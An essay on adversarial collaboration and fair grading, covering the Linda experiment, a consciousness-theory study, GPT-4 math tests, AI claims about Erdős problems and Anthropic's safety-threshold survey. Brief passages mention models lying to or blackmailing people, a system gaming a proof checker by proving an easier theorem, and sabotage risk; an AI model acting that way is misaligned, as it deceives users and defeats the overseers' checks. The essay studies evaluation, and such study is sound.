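Graders seldom settle a dispute by discussion when they expect different things of AI or value different kinds of work. An enthusiast and a sceptic can instead design a test together and agree on what each result would mean before they see any outputs. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration. The two sides can also make a bet, which takes less work, and have it decided by a judge both have accepted.

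*Keep your enemies close*, a paper on behavioural science, argues that researchers have so much freedom in choosing how to measure a concept that they can shield a favourite theory from failure. Open-science rules restrain this but don't prevent it. In AI, an enthusiast and a sceptic can each preregister a biased rubric. If each needs the other's approval, each can object to the other's rubric before it produces a result. Without such an arrangement, opposing scholars usually contradict each other for years and never change their minds, a pattern Clark (2022) jokes about in *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries*.

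### A protocol for opponents

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out rules for opponents who work together to settle a dispute. The two opponents agree on a first experiment, and each tries to name a result that would change their mind at least somewhat. They also say how they would interpret results that went against them. A neutral arbiter records these answers so that neither side can misremember them later.

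The arbiter also settles disagreements about the design and controls the data. Both sides accept beforehand that the first experiment will be inconclusive, because people who dislike a result usually think of something the experiment missed, so each side may propose one more experiment. The two sides then write a single article, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other side and explain what happened.

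The three psychologists based these rules partly on their own mistakes. They had presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) reports that Edwin Locke, who had earlier taken part in a similar collaboration, told them that the method, "though good, is not new".

Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about an experiment involving a fictional woman, Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Many people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman believed that people make this mistake because they judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. In some versions of the experiment, researchers asked how many of 100 women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". Hertwig suspected that some people took this to mean everyone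 in either group, just as "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only friends.

Hertwig proposed a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that it would remove the mistake. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that the mistake would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description:

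| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | Original phrase | Hertwig's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Students also estimate one other occupation | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2. No other categories (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3. Five other categories, ranked first (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman's view. In the second, the mistake disappeared with Hertwig's phrase, but it returned in the third. If either man had run only the follow-up he proposed, he could have published convincing evidence for his own view.

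Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people do not always judge by resemblance. But Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had "conclusively rejected" Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule it out. An atlas of replications, FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists a 2021 repeat that found the mistake with Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation, but no such mistake with a second character, James.

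### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and is located mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central part.

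Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. Leading supporters of both theories signed it, including Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch for the first and Stanislas Dehaene for the second. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The teams used a third of the data to refine the analysis and kept the rest for the final test.

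Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the results in Nature:

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back, and the front adds nothing | The front as well | Both areas revealed the type of image, but mostly only the back revealed which way it faced |
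| How long does the activity last? | At the back, as long as the image is visible | At the front, a burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | The back stayed active, but lost track of which way faces were turned. The front showed only the first burst |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | The front with specialised visual areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory. A measure added later found brief links, as the workspace theory predicts |

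The missing second burst was the biggest problem for the workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex recorded the predicted pattern, though the same analysis found it in ten electrodes elsewhere. The biggest problem for integrated information theory was the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the brain.

Each side then explained its failure. Tononi, Koch and their colleague Melanie Boly said the results supported their theory overall. They suggested the researchers had missed the synchrony because they had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. They also objected that the team had relaxed the agreed rule for choosing electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this, but report similar results using only electrodes that responded to the images.

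Dehaene emphasised the first burst, which the workspace theory had predicted. He suggested that people had stopped thinking about each image before it disappeared, so they did not consciously notice its disappearance. This could be true, but the experiment relied on the assumption that people consciously saw each image for as long as it was on the screen. A later preprint, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, adds that the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. Supporters of the theory could have made that objection before they agreed to the design.

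Ferrante and colleagues declined to pick a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. The preregistered plan makes this easier because readers can see that both theories failed tests their supporters had accepted, and that the explanations came afterwards. The plan also made vague claims more precise. The literature had no exact definition of the "posterior hot zone", the region that integrated information theory emphasises, so the organisers had each side list the brain regions relevant to its theory before the final analysis.

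An explanation offered after a failure is more credible if it leads to a new test. Dehaene proposed having the object in an image slip behind a screen, to make its disappearance more noticeable, and the other side called for denser electrodes. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice. Koch and Tononi are among its authors.

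### Whether opponents change their minds

Lucia Melloni, one of the project's leaders, says participants should agree beforehand to change their minds if the results go against them. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How Adversarial Collaboration Makes Better Science*, she then asks, "are people able or not to change their minds?"

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 people who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said that neither had, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said that the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough.

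Most collaborations gave mixed results, so participants often had no clear reason to abandon their theories. But that doesn't explain why nobody thought the other side had done better. Isch and colleagues suggest that people whose theories did badly may have been less likely to answer, or that motivated reasoning persists even in these collaborations.

Most participants still rated the work as better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would use the method again, though nine of them only under particular conditions. Everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, and Tetlock and Clark have long promoted the method. The survey is therefore good evidence that willing opponents can work together, but weak evidence that their research is better.

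### A sceptic and an enthusiast test GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 on science and mathematics. Davis had helped to publicise GPT-3's mistakes, and Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI. In his blog post *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson called the work an "adversarial collaboration". He was excited about language models and Davis was often sceptical of OpenAI's claims, but both wanted to test their preconceptions.

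In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) tested GPT-4 on 105 original problems, giving it either Wolfram Alpha, which answers mathematical and scientific queries, or Code Interpreter, which runs programs that GPT-4 writes. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) tried the same problems on o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model.

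| Problems | Author | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical | Davis | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 needing no calculation | Davis | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| 20 numerical | Aaronson | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 scored 26 per cent on the numerical problems written by Davis, the sceptic, and 72 per cent on those by Aaronson, the enthusiast. Davis liked elaborate problems with arbitrary details, such as the position of a rotated cube's corner, while Aaronson preferred questions that might come up in "casual geeky conversation". The gap doesn't show that either man rigged the test, but if each had published alone, their papers would have given very different impressions of the same system. Davis and Aaronson called the scores "meaningless in themselves" because they had chosen the problems so arbitrarily.

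They wrote all the problems and answers before testing, and they published the outputs with their comments. They reworded some ambiguous problems during the test and ran them again, and they dropped one after discovering that its correct answer was an open research question. However, their paper records no predictions, and no scores that would have changed either man's mind. They had no arbiter and graded the answers themselves, but most problems had a definite correct answer, so the grading needed little judgment except when they gave partial credit.

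The two men agreed that GPT-4 with either tool performed roughly like a middling undergraduate and was "far from reliable". They also agreed that it was much better than GPT-4 without the tools, though they admitted they had run few tests of GPT-4 alone. An opponent is a good check on disputed claims, but may not ask for evidence of something both sides already believe.

Neither man reported changing his mind. Aaronson wrote that they saw the same glass, with Davis looking mostly at the empty half and himself at the full half.

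### What a fuller collaboration could look like

A test of AI-written proofs could follow the 2001 protocol more closely. Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic each choose 20 problems, and both approve all 40. The sceptic agrees in writing that 30 or more sound proofs would show that the system can do such work, and the enthusiast agrees in writing that fewer than 15 would show that it can't. They agree that anything in between would leave the dispute open.

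Both then grade every proof without seeing the other's verdicts, and an adjudicator decides the cases where they differ. If the enthusiast passes 31 and the sceptic passes 23, the choice of grader changes the score by eight proofs, or 20 percentage points. If the sceptic passed nothing that the enthusiast failed, those eight proofs are the only ones in dispute, and if the adjudicator accepts five of them, the final score is 28. Neither side has to give up its claim, but neither can keep presenting its own count as the score.

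Both sides should choose the adjudicator before the test and accept the decisions as final. The adjudicator should not know which side wants each proof to pass. In the survey by Isch and colleagues, one arbiter hid the experimental conditions from herself while she analysed the data and wrote up the results. The adjudicator should also earn the same fee whatever the verdict. A short written reason for each decision would let readers spot mistakes.

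### Bets

A bet takes much less work than a joint study, because the parties need only a claim, a deadline, a stake and someone to judge the result. Having money at stake also gives them a reason to agree on what counts as success. The bet on AI images shows how much can still go wrong when the terms are vague or nobody is sure who the judge is.

In 1998 Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that scientists would find the signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* connects the concession to the results of the collaboration. Yet Koch also signed the response that found overall support for integrated information theory in the same data. These positions are compatible, since a theory can be promising without being established. Conceding was also easier because the bet was on a yes-or-no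 question and he had to give up only some wine, not a theory he had spent years defending.

We learn less from a bet than from a joint study about why someone was wrong. A bet may not even show how wrong they were. A person who thinks an AI has a 55 per cent chance of passing an exam should accept the same even-money bet as someone who thinks the chance is 99 per cent, but if the AI fails, the second person was much further off. If both sides publish their probabilities along with the terms, readers can see how wrong the loser was.

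### Grading against one's own interest

Suppose a sceptic bets that an AI will fail an exam, and then marks the exam. An A from the sceptic is better evidence of the AI's ability than an A from its developer, because a motivated sceptic would have looked for reasons to fail the answers and apparently couldn't find enough of them.

The difference can be large. Suppose half of a system's proofs are sound. A sceptical grader passes 70 per cent of the sound proofs and 5 per cent of the unsound ones, while an enthusiast passes 95 per cent of the sound and 40 per cent of the unsound. A proof the sceptic passes has a 93 per cent chance of being sound, compared with 70 per cent for one the enthusiast passes. But a proof the enthusiast fails has a 92 per cent chance of being unsound, compared with 76 per cent for one the sceptic fails.

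Davis's 2024 test is a real example, though he had no money at stake. He reported that o1-preview had solved 90 of the 105 problems and compared it to a strong mathematics or physics student. He thought of some harder questions about clockwise and anticlockwise routes but did not use them because they were not in the original set. In 2022 he and Marcus had criticised Scott Alexander for retesting only GPT-3's failures, and in his own 2024 test he also counted the problems that GPT-4 had solved.

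Davis may even have graded o1-preview too generously. He ran only three of the 12 problems about whether a list of cities goes clockwise, and credited the model with the other nine because its method would almost certainly work on them. He also describes errors in two numerical answers, including the direction of a swinging pendulum, but leaves them out of his list of wrong answers. Without credit for those 11 problems, the score would be 79 out of 105, still far above GPT-4's. Davis notes that the problems had been online for a year, so the answers might have been in o1-preview's training data, but he doubts that this made much difference.

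A grade against one's interest can still be wrong. A sceptic may overcompensate to look fair, or may gain more from the publicity of a conversion than from winning $100. Surprising concessions also attract more attention than predictable verdicts, so readers may hear about the one sceptic who passed an AI and not about the ten who failed it. Such a grade is most convincing when the grader committed, before seeing the work, to marking it and publishing the marks.

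### Cost, volunteers and narrow tests

Adversarial collaborations are slow. Most participants in the survey found them harder than their usual research, partly because they had to discuss every choice of method at length. The consciousness project began by March 2018 and published its main results in April 2025. A test of AI can be out of date much sooner than that. Davis and Aaronson had nearly finished testing Wolfram Alpha on the first two sets of problems when they learned that OpenAI had released Code Interpreter, and they had to start again with the new tool. By April 2024, OpenAI had stopped supporting plug-ins.

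Opponents can save time by agreeing on a test they can repeat on later models, as Davis did with o1-preview, provided they keep some of the problems secret. A bet will often be enough to settle a single yes-or-no claim.

Volunteers are also unlikely to represent everyone in the dispute. People who agree to work with an opponent are probably more moderate, or more confident of the result, than those who refuse. Participants in the survey advised choosing opponents who were open and respectful, which makes the project more pleasant but leaves out the people whose grading may be most biased. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting a theory's less prominent supporters when its main ones won't take part, but the main supporters can then say that those people did not speak for them.

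The two sides may also be able to agree only on a test that leaves out their main disagreement. The consciousness experiment tested claims about brain regions because researchers could not easily test the mathematical core of either theory. Outsiders disagree about how much those claims mattered. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, while *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* calls all three predictions "quite peripheral".

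Davis and Aaronson chose problems with short, definite answers. This made it easier for a sceptic and an enthusiast to agree on the scores, but it also excluded open-ended work from their test. Opponents who want to settle a dispute about open-ended work have to test some of it, even if they expect the adjudicator to give half of the verdicts.

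## Turning grades into a published claim

Even when every grader accepts a proof, someone still has to decide what it shows about the system that wrote it, and an accurate grade can lead to a misleading claim. A correct proof may repeat one from decades ago, answer an easier question than the one intended, depend on a person's idea, or settle something few mathematicians care about.

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left thousands of questions in his papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. He built the site for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, but AI companies soon realised they could test their systems on it.

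### Ten "previously unsolved" problems

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes the Columbia University mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney browsing Bloom's list one evening in October 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro used just a screenshot to find a published solution to one of the problems marked open. Sawhney and a colleague, Mark Sellke, then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem marked open.

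Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made partial progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, wrote, "This is embarrassing." Weil's post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised.

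The Decoder blamed the phrase "found solutions", which can mean either discovering a proof or locating an existing one, but "previously unsolved" was wrong on both readings.

A month later, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Sawhney and Sellke list ten problems for which GPT-5 located published solutions and ten more for which it located partial progress. They explain that "open" on Bloom's list roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without success. GPT-5 also contributed a new idea on Problem 848, and people solved the problem by combining that idea with earlier suggestions from the site's users.

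GPT-5's search was useful even though it found only old papers, and dismissing it would be the opposite mistake. The solution to Problem 1043 was a brief side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Even the standard review of the 1961 paper missed it. The paper that settles Problem 515 uses different vocabulary and never mentions Erdős. A good search can also save mathematicians effort. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on another of the problems before discovering that someone had already solved it. Bloom himself called GPT-5's search ability "already useful and impressive enough".

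GPT-5 can also reproduce a published proof without giving its source, so honest researchers can announce an old proof as a new one. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of half the answer. They were excited until they learned that Noga Alon had posted exactly the same argument nearly three years earlier. In a fresh conversation, GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper.

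### From 63 correct answers to one discovery

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, the agent it later entered in First Proof, on the 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's own checking step passed 212 answers. Mathematicians reviewed those and found 12 too ambiguous to grade, 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct.

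Fifty of the 63 correct answers addressed the wrong question. Some problem statements contained copying errors or omitted a condition, which often made them trivial. More often, Aletheia had chosen a different valid meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. For Problem 75, the site had copied Erdős accurately, but his own paper had misstated the problem. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, another public collection of AI solutions, labels answers of this kind "technicality". An enthusiast could fairly defend Aletheia's reasoning by saying that it answered the questions it received, but these answers should not be counted as fifty solved Erdős problems.

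The other 13 answered the intended question. In five cases Aletheia had identified a published solution, and in four it had written its own proof but people later found an earlier one. The remaining four answers contained something new. Two settled only part of a problem, and one, for Problem 652, followed immediately from known results. The fourth was for Problem 1051, which Feng and colleagues call "slightly non-trivial".

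| What counts as success | Problems | Share of the 200 graded answers | Share of all 700 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Answers the intended question | 13 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Contains something new | 4 | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| New and complete | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| New, complete and more than an immediate consequence of known results | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The same week of work therefore gives a success rate of either 31.5 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The rates calculated over all 700 problems could be too low, because nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia's own check rejected. *From Solvers to Research* also objects to treating 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs. The 13 include existing solutions that Aletheia located, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

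Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof for the one problem in the last row, and one rejected it because a key step relied on unnamed "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper uses a proof from a later run. If the team had counted only first attempts that every grader accepted, the last row would be zero.

Checking whether the solutions were new took longer than checking whether they were correct. The number of new results fell from nine to four as people found earlier work. Part of that drop came after the team had shown its solutions to outside experts and then published them. Feng and colleagues add that none of the four would deserve a research paper on its own. This verdict is easier to believe because Google DeepMind would have benefited from a more flattering one.

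### Problem 728

Problem 728 shows how a verdict can change when people settle what the question means. The problem is to find how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where 4!, for example, means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Without further conditions this is trivial, because if a equals n, the two products are identical and b can be as large as we like. Bloom's site did not make clear which conditions Erdős had intended.

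On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate who later commented on First Proof, announced a proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, had turned it into a formal proof in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that users of the site agreed Barreto had settled one version of the problem, but called it a partial result and identified the version they thought Erdős meant. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a second formal proof. This proof shows that a + b can exceed n by a multiple of the logarithm of n even when a and b are both close to half of n.

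Some users believed the second proof relied on a person's mathematical observation. Barreto said it did not, and the mathematician Terence Tao supported him. But people had chosen the problem, clarified the question and asked for the stronger result. Quanta Magazine reports that Barreto and his friend Liam Price had also learned to get better results from GPT-5.2 by making open problems sound easier than they were. "Autonomous" is fair if it means the AI systems found the mathematics, but it would mislead a reader who thought they worked alone.

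A user with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched for one and found nothing. Then Carl Pomerance, who had published related work in 2015, said he could get a similar result by modifying his own argument, and soon wrote it up. The theorem seems to have been new, but the method was close to existing work. An enthusiast and a sceptic can agree on all these facts and still describe the result differently, one as the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously and the other as a derivative proof.

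### What a computer-checked proof settles

A properly checked Lean proof removes almost all doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and the grader's wishes have no influence on the result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains how to stop an AI system from cheating. The checker keeps its own copy of the statement, so a system cannot pass by proving an easier theorem or redefining a term. It also rejects extra assumptions and reruns the whole proof through Lean's core program.

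The formal statement may still differ from the intended one, as with OpenAI's fluid result. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine statements came from seven problems, of which the agent clearly solved four. Whether it solved a fifth depends on what "density" means. The agent proved the claim under one definition and disproved it under another, and the question is open under a third, though Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved. The other two problems remain open. The count could therefore be five or four instead of nine, even if every Lean proof is correct.

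Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show who had the main idea, whether the result is important, or whether it is new. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved Problem 397, which turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

### Eight kinds of AI contribution

Tao set up a public wiki that sorts AI contributions to the Erdős problems by type. It is no longer updated, but *From Solvers to Research* counted the problems in each category as of 30 June 2026:

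| Category | Problems | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | Little human involvement, no comparable earlier work found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | Little human involvement, comparable work found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | Little human involvement, comparable work known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | AI helped to look for earlier work |
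| Formalization | 184 | A formal version of a proof or result |
| Rewriting | 9 | AI helped with the writing |
| Computation | 3 | AI helped with calculations |

An enthusiast could add the top three rows and report up to 118 problems with little human involvement, while a sceptic could count only the 57 in the first row. Both totals may include partial, unverified and even incorrect solutions, which the wiki also lists. Neither total can give a success rate, because the wiki doesn't record how many problems people tried. An entry in the first row moves to the second if someone finds an earlier proof.

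The categories don't measure importance. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. He makes exceptions for a few, including the famous unit distance problem, and calls their solution "a watershed moment".

Bloom and the research group Epoch AI then built a test from 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures still open in August 2026. In the first results, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and four other AI systems solved none. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 (25 per cent) had been solved, counting solutions from all sources, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore quote very different figures from the same test. Epoch AI lists its official runs, its own less systematic attempts and outsiders' solutions separately, so readers can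 see why the figures differ.

### Crediting the large results of 2026

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about the answer, and nine mathematicians published a companion paper that checked and explained the proof. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal "without any hesitation". This was strong evidence that the result mattered. But the original paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author, so readers couldn't tell from it what people at the company had contributed. Feng and colleagues argue that mathematics papers should always have human authors, because only people can take responsibility for errors and missing citations.

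Formal proofs did not prevent disputes over credit. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI released ten results in August, all with Lean proofs, and that researchers in the field then raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. Lean cannot test that possibility. Testing it would require dated drafts and a record of what the model had access to.

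In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, again with no human authors, and about half were unverified at the time. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14. It also disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, which is more information about failures than most announcements include. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, but dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate, because OpenAI selected and combined the outputs, and one group can contain several theorems or alternative proofs.

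Anthropic's largest results have a person's name on them. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found while working with Claude. The difference between the companies' bylines may only reflect how each prefers to assign credit, so it isn't good evidence that OpenAI's systems work alone and Anthropic's need a mathematician. To compare how independently the systems work, readers would need to know who chose each problem, suggested approaches and corrected mistakes.

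### A reporting template

In a 2026 lecture, Tao identified four weaknesses in the evidence from such announcements, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarise. Companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, don't make clear how much people helped, and may not know how much of a solution was already in the literature. A short standard report could cover most of this. Here it is for Google DeepMind's study:

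| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strictest defensible result | One new, complete solution that was more than an immediate consequence of known results, or none if every grader had to accept the first attempt |
| Loosest defensible result | 13 problems addressed, nine of them with solutions already in the literature |
| Denominator | 700 problems marked open. The system's own check passed 212 answers, and mathematicians gave a definite grade to 200 |
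| Human help | People chose the list, rejected wrong answers, searched the literature and rewrote the proofs without changing their core logic |
| Graders' interests | Google DeepMind built the system and led the grading. Outside experts advised on novelty |
| Corrections | The number of new results fell from nine to four, and the team adds notes to the paper when earlier work turns up |

A rule is defensible if a reader who knew all the facts would still accept the headline as fair. Counting the 63 technically correct answers as solved Erdős problems fails that test, because fifty of them missed the point of the question. The result behind Weil's announcement would have ranged from no new solutions under the strictest rule to ten located solutions under the loosest. He could have avoided having to delete the announcement by writing that GPT-5 searched for solutions to about 700 problems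 listed as open and found published ones for ten.

*From Solvers to Research* proposes a longer checklist for full papers, which also covers software versions, computing resources and unresolved objections. It omits the strictest and loosest results and the graders' interests. Those interests can change after the grading, so the statement should be dated. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, announced two months later that he was joining OpenAI. Readers would want to know this, although there is little reason to think that his praise was biased, since Gowers was at least as enthusiastic.

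A correction policy should specify who will investigate a reported error, how soon, and where the new figure will appear. Barreto handled one mistake well. On Christmas morning 2025 he posted a solution to Problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, and Barreto admitted the error on the site and urged everyone to search the literature more carefully.

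Corrections spread more slowly once other people have repeated the original number. Google DeepMind's revised paper of February 2026 reports four new solutions and nine from the literature. *From Solvers to Research*, which covers work up to October, still gives five and eight.

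## Grading a model as safe or dangerous

On dangerous tasks, such as working out how to make a virus, developers have reason to want a low grade, because it can let them release a model without further precautions. Some people who study the dangers of AI have the opposite incentive, since a report that a model lied to or blackmailed someone attracts far more attention than a report that it behaved normally.

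### A survey of sixteen employees

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its safety policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to identify the most serious risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

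Anthropic had built automated tests to rule out that a model had reached this threshold, but most of them could no longer do so for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives its score on one set of research tasks as 0.61. A score below 0.60 would have ruled the threshold out. On another task, the model used experimental software to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup.

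Anthropic concluded that these tests no longer provided useful evidence, not that the model had crossed the threshold. This is reasonable, because a model can excel at short, well-defined tasks and still be unable to do a researcher's whole job. But it meant that Anthropic could have cleared the model on the basis of low scores, and only looked for other evidence because the scores were high.

That other evidence was mainly a survey of 16 technical staff on whether better software tools around Opus 4.6 could, within three months, make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already replace one.

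Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into such a replacement.

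In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi wondered whether the follow-up amounted to reminding people how important it was not to say yes. He also asked how many yes answers would have compelled Anthropic to act. Anthropic had not set a number, though it said it would expect "many affirmative responses" about a model that had crossed the threshold. Zvi quotes Peter Barnett of MIRI, who called the reliance on a survey "totally against the spirit of the original RSP" (Anthropic's safety policy).

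When Anthropic released the previous model, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments". It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February. The model was also already running under the security standard that the threshold requires. Finding that the model had crossed the threshold would therefore have burdened Anthropic less than the criticism suggests, so the company had less reason to avoid that finding.

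### What METR found

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that relied on the survey. In May, METR (2026) announced that it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) gives the details.

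One of METR's more serious objections concerned the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered estimates of both 1 per cent and 45 per cent. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 45 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Zvi argued that even a 10 per cent chance should have been enough to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

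METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The heading of the table containing the most important question referred to abilities that a replacement researcher would have "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor, and the opening statement was at least accurate, but the heading showed employees what their employer expected before they gave their own view.

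The report also miscounted one of the five people Anthropic contacted, who never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the response as a no. METR suggested reporting instead that 15 participants put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and that one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to make the correction and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption.

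The follow-up is harder to judge. Suppose 100 employees take such a survey. Twenty believe the model could replace a researcher and 80 believe it couldn't, but one in ten of each group ticks the wrong box. The survey will show 26 yes answers, eight of them mistakes, and 74 no answers, two of them mistakes. If the company talks only to the people who said yes, and everyone corrects their mistakes, the yes count falls to 18, which is closer to the true figure of 20 than the original 26 was.

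Checking only the unusual answers can therefore make a survey more accurate, because those are more likely to be mistakes. But checking only the yes answers can only lower the number of them. If the conversations also persuade people who meant their yes to change it, nobody is checking the no answers for mistakes that would offset the loss. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

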